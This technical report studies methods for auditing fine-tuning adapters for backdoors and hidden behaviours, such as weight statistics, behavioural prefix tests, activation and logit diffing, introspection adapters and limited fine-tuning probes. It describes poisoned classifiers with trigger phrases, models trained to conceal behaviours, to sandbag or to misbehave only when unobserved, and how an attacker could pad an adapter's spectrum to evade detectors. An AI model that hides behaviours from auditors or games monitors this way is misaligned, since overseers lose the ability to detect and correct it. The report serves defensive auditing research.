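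The classifier's score is less closely tied to behaviour than the AUCs suggest. On a set of harmful requests, the healthy adapters complied 11.2% of the time, those with inverted harmlessness 26.6%, and those with inverted helpfulness 15.3%. The score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance across 24 adapters, but nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects which group an adapter belonged to. The adapters with inverted helpfulness scored about as high as those with inverted harmlessness but complied only slightly more often than the healthy ones.

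### One score on three base models

Lelle tested the same weight statistics on more than one base model, keeping the task, trigger phrase and training settings the same. His adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B include the poisoned prompt-injection classifier described at the start.

For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, he divided the norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these values, so it is high when training has changed some matrices much more than others. He compared four clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. In units of 0.0001, the clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned scores from 1.062 to 1.119, so the AUC was 1.000.

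He then trained new adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the AUC of several of his statistics on each base model.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 2.5 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 3.2 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
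| Attention norm divided by MLP norm | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Average entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

The score that was perfect on the 1.5B model is little better than guessing on the other two models. On Llama, the average norm separates poisoned adapters from clean ones instead. On the 7B model, none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded an AUC of 0.70, and the best one identified 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

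On the 7B model, the score depended more on the random seed than on the poisoning. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ regardless of the number of poisoned examples, and those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. On average, poisoning shifted the score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of it on the 7B model. Lelle attributes the variation between seeds to the adapter's random starting values, though in his setup the seed also controlled the order of the training data.

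The threshold set at rank 16 doesn't work for adapters of other ranks on the same base. At rank 8, both clean and poisoned adapters scored below it, so it would have missed every backdoor. At rank 32, both groups scored above it, so it would have flagged every clean adapter. Within each rank, the score still separated the two groups perfectly. The rank is in the configuration file, so a detector can adjust for it once someone has trained clean adapters at that rank.

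#### Poisoned training without a working backdoor

An adapter can score high on the 1.5B model without having a backdoor. Lelle also trained adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. Their attack success rates were 0%, 0% and 1.7%, no higher than the clean adapter's 1.7%. But they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score of 1.052. The one with 10 poisoned examples scored slightly higher than an adapter with 25 (1.111), whose backdoor worked every time.

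The score therefore seems to respond to something about training on poisoned data, whether or not a backdoor results. Each poisoned example is an injection labelled "benign", which conflicts with the clean examples, so wrong labels without any trigger might raise the score too. There is only one adapter at each count, so the exact order may be chance. Even so, a detector that flags all three is responding to how they were trained rather than to their behaviour.

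Lelle's results also conflict with the idea that a backdoor concentrates the spectrum. On the 1.5B model, his direct measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to chance. The two studies differ in base model, task, trigger and adapted layers, so each finding may hold in its own setting.

The size of the change isn't a reliable guide to which matrices matter. Poisoning increased the norm of the MLP's gate matrices most, by an average of 2.9%, and increased the norm of the down matrices, which write to the residual stream, by 1.9%. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. The attack worked on 73% of inputs before any replacement. Replacing the gate outputs at the most effective layers lowered this to 10%, and replacing the down outputs lowered it to 3%.

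#### How much the small samples can support

The perfect separation on the 1.5B model is unlikely to be luck. If the scores had nothing to do with poisoning, the chance of all four clean adapters scoring below all 30 poisoned ones would be about 1 in 46,000. With three of each, as on Llama, it is 1 in 20, and Lelle tried 19 statistics. Several of these are correlated, so the four perfect results on Llama are weaker evidence than they seem, and Lelle himself calls the guarantee weak.

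The threshold is less reliable than the AUC because it was set at the highest of four clean scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four. The detector could therefore be expected to flag about 20% of clean adapters, although it flagged none of those four.

The study is a preprint by one author and covers one small classification task. He chose the best statistic and measured its AUC on the same adapters, which makes the successes less certain than the failure on the 7B model. There, choosing the best of many statistics should have helped, but it still didn't produce a usable detector.

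### Running the combined model instead

Lelle compared the weight score with a behavioural detector, which needs the base because it runs the combined model.

1. Choose 21 prefixes, such as citations of standards, claims of authority and random rare phrases.
2. Put each prefix in front of known injections, and record how often the model labels them "benign".
3. Subtract the average rate over all prefixes from the highest rate. A large gap means that some prefix has an unusual effect. The average rate is a second statistic, for backdoors that respond to many prefixes.

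On the 1.5B model, this caught all 30 poisoned adapters, even when the prefixes did not include the exact trigger, as long as they included other RFC citations. With every RFC citation removed, the gap caught 25 and the average rate caught 26. The missed adapters had all been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor was unreliable. The weight score caught the adapters that the behavioural detector missed, so the two complement each other on this base model.

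The behavioural thresholds worked on the other bases without retuning. On the 7B model, the six poisoned adapters had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85, and the clean one had a gap of 0.016. On Llama, the three poisoned adapters had gaps between 0.17 and 0.60, and the clean one had a gap of 0.012. A threshold of 0.025 classified all eleven adapters correctly.

This is probably because the measurement includes the base. A rate of wrong labels means the same thing on every base, while a norm of 0.0001 doesn't. The comparison on Llama also shows how much the base contributes to what an adapter learns. On the 1.5B Qwen model, the backdoor responded to almost any RFC citation. On Llama, the same poisoned data produced a backdoor that responded to the opening token "per", so even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" triggered it 85% to 90% of the time. On Qwen, that phrase was one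 of the random prefixes, which triggered the backdoor 3% of the time on average.

The behavioural detector can also fail. Lelle trained three more adapters for the 1.5B model with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the prefixes included nothing similar, the poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had 0.029, so the gap did not separate them. With the full set of prefixes, that clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold, which would have caused a false alarm. Running the model tests the update together with the base, but only on the prompts included in the test.

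### The case for a fixed base

The best defence of delta-only detectors is that they don't need to work on every base model. A hub may hold hundreds of adapters for exactly the same base weights. When the base is fixed, the delta determines the effect, so a detector might learn to predict the effect from the delta alone, given enough labelled examples.

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied rank-1 adapters for a single image generator, each trained to draw one face. Using 5,734 adapters with labels such as "bald" or "eyeglasses", they fitted a direction in the raw adapter weights for each attribute. Moving an adapter along the "bald" direction made its face gradually lose its hair, while the skin tone, expression and framing stayed the same. A weighted sum of an adapter's weights therefore gives information about its pictures, and changing that sum changes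 the pictures.

In the same study, Grävinghoff and colleagues write that comparing adapters is meaningful because they all modify the weights of one shared base model. Their accuracy on held-out adapters may slightly overstate how well the method works. The full collection has a median of six adapters per face, and they split it by adapter, so versions of one face can be in both the training and the test set.

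The defence is right about what is possible on a fixed base, but it doesn't show that the delta contains the behaviour, because training the classifier already involved the base. In W2T's prediction of science scores, the labels came from running the combined models. The labels for faces, emotions and poisoned data recorded what each adapter was trained on. No one had to run the finished model to get those labels, but gradient descent had already run the base thousands of times to turn the data into a delta. The classifier learns how data relates to weights on that base.

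The detector also learns only about the kinds of update in its training examples. Han and colleagues took a W2T encoder trained on ARC-Easy adapters and used it, without further training and with the same base model, to find adapters for the same task in a mixed collection. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, it scored 99 for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of questions of the same type. For GSM8K mathematics problems it scored only 25, below the 33 achieved by comparing the raw weights.

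When the base model is updated, a developer no longer has evidence that the detector's calibration is right, because adapters trained for the new version may have a different range of scores. On the 7B Qwen model, the highest norm-spread score was 0.642 × 10⁻⁴, below the threshold of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ from the 1.5B model, so a developer who kept the old threshold would have passed all 19 poisoned adapters. If an old adapter is moved to the new version, its effect may change, as Lin and colleagues found with their OLMo 2 checkpoints, but the detector's verdict can't, because the adapter's weights are the same.

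Two close versions of a base model may well be similar enough for a detector to keep working on both, just as many deltas kept working when moved between Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The studies above don't test this, because they compare different model families and sizes. A developer would have to test the detector again with labelled adapters for the new version, and the earlier backdoor detector needed 500 adapters for one base model.

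### What a verdict supports

If a detector was trained on adapters with the same base, the same rank and a similar method, a positive verdict is evidence that an adapter is bad, because it resembles known bad ones. How likely a flagged adapter is to be bad also depends on how common bad adapters are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 adapters on a hub have backdoors, and a detector has the error rates of the 97% version, catching 96% of poisoned adapters and flagging 2% of clean ones. It would flag 96 poisoned adapters and 198 clean ones, so a flag raises an adapter's chance of being poisoned from 1% to about 33%. That is a good reason to examine the adapter before accusing its author.

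The flag also reflects how the adapter was made, not necessarily how it behaves. Lelle's adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had suspicious weights but no working backdoor, and Paul's adapters with inverted helpfulness had high scores but little extra harm. To find out what a flagged adapter does, someone has to run or study it together with its base model.

A negative verdict supports much less. With the same error rates, it would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.04%, but only for backdoors like those in the training set. For any other behaviour there are no error rates, so this calculation can't be done.

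An ordinary spectrum is therefore not evidence that an adapter has no effect. In an early trial with seven adapters, Paul found that the summary statistics had returned to within 4% of the healthy average after 600 steps of training on inverted preferences, when he reports that behaviour had diverged most. A classifier that used the pattern across layers still separated the two groups, but checking only the averages would have missed the worst adapter. A small norm is no better as evidence, because the effect of a small update depends on how sensitive the base model is to it.

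An attacker can also shape the spectrum on purpose. Suppose the activations entering a matrix are always close to zero along three directions. Adapter components that act only on those directions will hardly affect the output, however strong they are. An attacker whose backdoor has singular values (4, 0, 0, 0) could add three such components to get (4, 4, 4, 4). This raises the entropy from 0 to 1.39 and leaves the behaviour almost unchanged. It also doubles the norm, so evading a detector that uses both measures would take more care. The attacker needs the base model, which is public, to find these directions, and the defender needs it to discover that the added components have little effect.

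## Methods that read the delta together with its base

Anyone who can run an adapter also has its base model, so an auditor rarely has to judge the adapter file alone. The auditor can use the base's weights directly, compare the base's activations with the combined model's, or run the combined model and study its outputs. The argument against a universal delta-only detector doesn't apply to these methods, because the same delta on another base gives them a different input. They still have gaps, and most need far more computation than computing a list of singular values does.

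### Reading the weights

When an adapted matrix writes to the residual stream, an auditor can multiply the delta's strongest output directions by the base model's unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose logits each direction raises most.

*From LoRA to Language* (2026) tries this "weight lens" on three adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words came first in at least one list. This is weak evidence about the adapters, because a word can easily come first in one of so many lists. The model has 28 layers, the lens covers two matrices in each, and each direction can be read with either sign, so even one direction per matrix gives 112 lists.

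The lists also skip every layer between the adapted matrix and the output. Running the game with only part of a delta applied was more informative. With one complete adapter, the model won 90% of 60 games and followed a particular rule 90% of the time. With only the adapter's MLP part, both figures were 92%. With only its attention part, the model still won 77% of the games but followed the rule 7% of the time, so following the rule depends mainly on the MLP part.

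Another option is to read every weight of the combined model, since θ + Δ determines everything it does. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to take the rows of a small transformer's matrices as input. It predicted the small transformer's outputs with 99% accuracy when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the remaining steps. When it processed a whole MLP block at once, accuracy stalled at 45%, about the same as a classifier that ignores the MLP weights.

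They then trained it to answer questions about faults in the weights, using ten kinds of harmless fault and no backdoors. It still detected backdoors with an AUC of 0.93 when the trigger was the first token. Across four kinds of attack, the AUC was 0.81, and it was lowest, at 0.74, for triggers at the last token, which mostly bypass the attention matrices.

These transformers had only about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues note that feeding in full matrices takes too much compute beyond a few million weights. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoors, the method also wrongly flagged 20% of clean models. Because the method doesn't use the original weights, it can describe the combined model but can't identify which of that model's properties came from the delta.

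### Comparing activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, which is unrelated to the fine-tuning, and study the difference between the two models' activations. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps.

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text and record the residual stream halfway through the network at each of the first five tokens.
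2. Subtract the base's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat a word, and record which tokens the model predicts. This technique is called Patchscope.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers.

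Patchscope gave tokens such as "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and the steered model answered unrelated requests with text about cakes. The average difference, measured here on unrelated text, is an estimate of what Gröger and colleagues call the shared part of a fine-tuning change.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The models had been trained on false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference for cats and a game of guessing a secret word. A GPT-5 agent received the activation results, could send five prompts to each pair of base and fine-tuned models, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models, while an agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified the details less often, earning one of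 the top two grades on a five-grade scale for only 30% of the models.

The traces seem to come from the narrowness of the training data. If every example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the base model's. The model then predicted the fine-tuning data less well in all three cases they tried. In two of them, it predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if the direction were a form of overfitting.

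Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes much of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about false facts weakened it substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the agents no longer reliably identified even the topic. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so the method sometimes fails partly because the model has learned less. But the broad training that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no readable trace, even though it changes behaviour greatly. The absence of a trace is therefore poor evidence that an adapter is harmless.

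Averaging differences over web text can also hide a backdoor, because a trigger that is rare or absent in the text adds little or nothing to the average. The same can happen when an auditor averages the base's sensitivity over inputs.

Other methods break the activations into many separate directions instead of averaging them. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), a separate network learns one dictionary of directions for both the base and fine-tuned models, with extra weight on directions that change between the two. On ten narrowly fine-tuned models, the method found directions that caused the new behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched methods that don't use them.

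### Comparing the outputs

The scores a model gives to possible next tokens contain more information than the text it writes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores directly. For a token v and a context x, they compute

Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's score for v) − (base model's score for v)

which is the behavioural effect E from the formal argument, for one token's score. At every position in a large sample of text, they note the tokens whose scores rose most, and then count which tokens appear most often in these lists.

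Suppose the base model gives "cake" a one-in-a-million chance in some context, and fine-tuning raises its score by 4 while the other scores hardly change. Since e⁴ is about 55, the chance becomes roughly 55 in a million. A reader of the model's text would almost certainly never see the word there, but it could still top the list of increases.

This explains why the method can work on diluted training data. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on mixtures from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Their method found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an auditing agent given the tokens also scored higher.

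They also tried a harder case, a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning. In one pass over the text, they found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Such tokens are only clues to the model's behaviour. A reader who sees "cake" in the list can't tell whether the model gives good baking advice, lies about baking or changes the subject. The choice of text also matters because a behaviour that depends on the user's language may show up only in multilingual text.

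Another technique, logit diff amplification, adds a multiple of the difference to the scores as the model generates text, which makes rare behaviours more common. If the multiple is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe how two models' written outputs differ. An improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more general terms.

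### Keeping only the strongest component

An auditor can also change the delta before running it. In rank truncation, the auditor keeps only the strongest singular component of each matrix in the delta, adds these components to the base in place of the full delta, and questions the resulting model.

AuditBench, a set of 56 fine-tuned models for testing audit methods, is well suited to trying this. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and was further trained not to admit to it. The hope is that the strongest component encodes the behaviour and the weaker ones encode its concealment.

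In a trial with all 56 adapters, each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited it to confess. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of cases when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% when it had learned from example conversations.

This gap may have little to do with the components. Before they were trained to conceal the behaviour, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't produce a confession from a model that was unlikely to confess before that training. Nobody has yet shown that the behaviour and the concealment occupy different components.

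The method also suits models with a single secret. On the model with 52 biases, the truncated adapter led to no correct guesses at rank 1 and three at ranks 2 and 3.

The truncation step ranks components by their singular values, which depend on the delta alone. If the base is very sensitive to a weaker component's direction, that component can affect behaviour more than the strongest one. Truncation also changes the delta, so the auditor still has to check any resulting confession against the full adapter.

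### Training the model to describe its change

Diff Interpretation Tuning trains a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model say what its fine-tuning changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start from one fixed base θ and many deltas Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, each with a known description yᵢ. They then train a single adapter D so that, for every i,

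f(θ + Δᵢ + D; question) gives yᵢ

For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 deltas, trained D on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. Each delta makes the model mention a secret topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt starts with a particular three-digit code. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

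On Qwen3-4B, the method's average grade was 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model the same question without D and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The method did about as well as asking the 20 questions with the secret code included, although D was never shown the code. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, with a grade of 4.66. D had trained only on rank-1 deltas, but it also worked on LoRA deltas of higher rank and, less reliably, on full fine-tunes.

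Even after Goel and colleagues retrained D to name the trigger code, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that a model can produce a hidden topic by partly activating the behaviour, while finding the code requires working out what input a detector responds to, and that this may be much harder.

An adapter trained on one kind of change also barely worked on another. The adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on deltas trained on a news story, and an adapter for news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

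#### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to a larger model and a wider range of behaviours. Their main adapter for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained using 598 fine-tuned models in six categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and odd habits that rarely appear. They then used direct preference optimisation to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

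On AuditBench, an investigating agent with this adapter found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses a model's internals. The adapter also generalised to attacks unlike anything in its training. In one test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally otherwise. For seven of the nine, the adapter's reports led to the correct identification of this behaviour at least once in five attempts, although they never mentioned the cipher.

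The reports can leave out important information. For the model with 52 biases, the reports produced with the adapter revealed 16, compared with two when Shenoy and colleagues asked the model directly. The adapter's reports never mentioned the purpose behind all the biases, which was to maximise a reward model's score.

False reports are a bigger problem for an auditor. The adapter often describes behaviours from its training set when applied to models that lack them, especially the original base. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from other misaligned models. A single report is therefore weak evidence without a comparison.

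A very small adapter is enough to elicit some of these reports. On Qwen3-14B, a constant vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The information account of elicitation implies that the combined model already contains most of the information needed for such a report.

#### Separating the base from the update

In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the adapter D works inside the fine-tuned model and has no access to the original model for comparison. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives its adapter part of that comparison. At every adapted matrix, the adapter receives the base matrix's output and the amount fine-tuning adds to it as two separate vectors.

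They also ran a more realistic test, using 213 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face instead of models with planted behaviours. They measured how each adapter changed its base's answers to 1,523 safety prompts. The describing adapter had to report, on a five-step scale, whether the model had become safer or riskier in a given category, such as cyberattacks.

The table shows results on Qwen3-14B where both the adapters and the categories were new. The score is macro-F1, which gives each of the five labels equal weight, so an adapter can't score well by always giving the most common label.

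| Input to the describing adapter | Score |
|---|---|
| Base output and update, separately | 32.5 |
| Base output only | 18.4 |
| Update only | 17.4 |
| Sum of the two | 17.5 |
| Random guessing | 16.9 |

This is direct evidence that the update and the base are more informative together than either is alone. It doesn't test a true delta-only method, because the "update only" vector depends on activations the base computed, and the describing adapter still runs inside the combined model.

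On Gemma3-12B, the full method gave the right label 50.6% of the time, slightly less than the 51.0% from always choosing the most common training label. A simple classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations was competitive, and did better when the adapters were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues say these scores do not establish a clear practical advantage, though their adapter can also write a report, which a classifier can't.

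#### A new base needs a new adapter

A describing adapter D is itself a weight delta, so its effect also depends on the weights it is added to. D works across many fine-tuned models because they all have the form θ + Δᵢ with the same base θ, and training has adjusted D to directions that θ uses. On a different base, the directions D reads may represent something else, or its matrices may have the wrong dimensions.

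Replacing the base therefore means making a new set of labelled fine-tunes and training D again. For Goel and colleagues' hidden topics, the new set would contain 4,660 deltas. Once D is trained, checking another adapter for the same base takes only a few questions, so the method suits a hub or company that keeps one base for a long time. D might still work on a close relative of the base, as many ordinary deltas do, but an auditor would have to test it on fine-tunes of that relative with known behaviours.

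### Fine-tuning the model a little further

Most of the methods so far try to find out what a given delta does. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead make new deltas to probe a model for hidden behaviours. If the model already has a hidden behaviour, a tightly restricted update should be enough to reveal it, while a model without the behaviour should need a larger update to produce it.

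The dormant-branch example shows why the size of the probe matters. A delta of 0.03 is too small to switch on the branch in either network (b = −0.05 or b = −0.2), and a delta of 0.3 switches it on in both, so only a probe of intermediate size can tell the two networks apart.

The procedure for a language model is as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred examples that openly show the suspected behaviour.
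2. Choose a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and train only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Have a language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. Call this score e(p).
4. Repeat with other fractions, including all the parameters, and compute R(p) = e(p)/e(1).
5. Do the same with a control, which can be a model believed not to have the behaviour or a set of examples of some other behaviour.

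R is called the recovered elicitability. If the score is 40 after training 5% of the parameters and 80 after training all of them, R is 0.5. Dividing by e(1) adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others, but makes R unreliable when e(1) is close to zero.

#### Models that ten attacks could not separate

Kane and colleagues first trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a hidden fault such as flattery, laziness or failing to mention obvious dangers. The fault appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each model had a control that was trained on the same kinds of prompt but always behaved well.

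The next test used ten attacks to try to expose the faults. Five put words at the start of the model's answer to push it towards the fault, and five were prompts to play a character other than an assistant. With 100 answers per attack from each model, the faulty models and their controls showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

Training 5% of the parameters on 450 open examples separated every pair. The examples didn't mention oversight, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. In a further test without controls, Kane and colleagues trained each faulty model on all five behaviours. In four of the five models, training 5% of the parameters brought out the model's own fault nearly as strongly as full training did, but brought out the other behaviours less strongly. The exception was the model whose fault was laziness, which all the models were slow to learn.

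The useful fraction varied between experiments.

| Model under test | Compared with | Suspected behaviour | Fractions that separated them clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | Matching controls | The planted fault | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven AuditBench models | Qwen3-14B, their base | One related to the planted behaviour | 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | Expressing emotional distress | 15–25% |
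| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The same model with other examples | Claiming to have run code | 5–10% |

The AuditBench experiment is the closest to an audit of a downloaded adapter, because its control was the base model, which anyone with an adapter also has. The auditor trains the same kind of probe on θ and on θ + Δ, and checks whether the behaviour comes out more easily with the adapter in place. The probing examples were only related to each hidden behaviour, so a rough suspicion of the behaviour can be enough. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen the seven models partly because their hidden behaviours were clearly visible compared with the base.

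#### The Qwen3.6 result

Gemma and Qwen3.6 are more realistic tests because nobody planted their behaviours. Earlier researchers ran a large automated search and found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out or recommend hard drugs.

Before the probing, Qwen3.6 did not claim to have run code when given Kane and colleagues' test prompts. After they trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for the other two. When they trained all the parameters, the model learned every behaviour, so the difference disappeared.

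The result matches the search, but safety training could also explain it. Safety training probably makes angry outbursts and advice to take drugs harder to learn than a false claim about code, so a model with no hidden tendencies might also learn the false claim first. Comparing the same behaviour across models avoids this problem, but Gemma, Qwen and OLMo differ in many ways besides their tendency to express distress. The planted faults provide the cleanest evidence, because each control closely matches the model under test.

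The method has no measured rates of false alarms or missed behaviours yet, so an R of 0.64 can't be turned into a probability that a behaviour is present. It needs examples of a suspected behaviour, so it can't find one that the auditor hasn't thought of. It also doesn't recover the trigger. Kane and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

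### What a verdict should name

A statement such as "this adapter is safe" leaves out most of what determines whether it is true. A verdict should give enough detail for others to rebuild the same combined model and repeat the test.

These methods need the exact base weights. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can identify them, whereas a model's name isn't reliable enough. A copy of the base compressed to four bits per weight is a different base for this purpose.

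**The delta.** This also needs a hash, along with a list of any other adapters in use, since deltas can interact.

Doubling the scaling factor α in the configuration file doubles the update without changing the file that holds A and B. A hash of the A and B file alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the update.

Merging a very small change into bfloat16 weights can erase it through rounding. The same change can survive if the adapter runs as a separate branch beside the base matrix, so the same files can produce different outputs in the two set-ups.

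The inputs tested include the questions, the system prompt and the number of answers per prompt. Testing without the standard system prompt hid most of the trait in Nief and colleagues' student models.

A verdict on the prompt-injection classifier from the start of this report might be that the model caught all 3,000 injections in a named test set, with a given adapter file at a scaling of 2 on a given copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct in bfloat16. If those injections are a random sample of the ones the application will receive, this result supports a miss rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. It provides no evidence about injections from another source, such as an attacker who knows a secret phrase. Lelle's behavioural detector had the same limit.

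Running the combined model therefore shows only how it behaves on the inputs the auditor tried. That can be enough in a narrow application. If a program only sends the model one of 500 fixed prompts and always takes the highest-scoring token, an auditor can run all 500 on the same set-up and read every answer the model will give.
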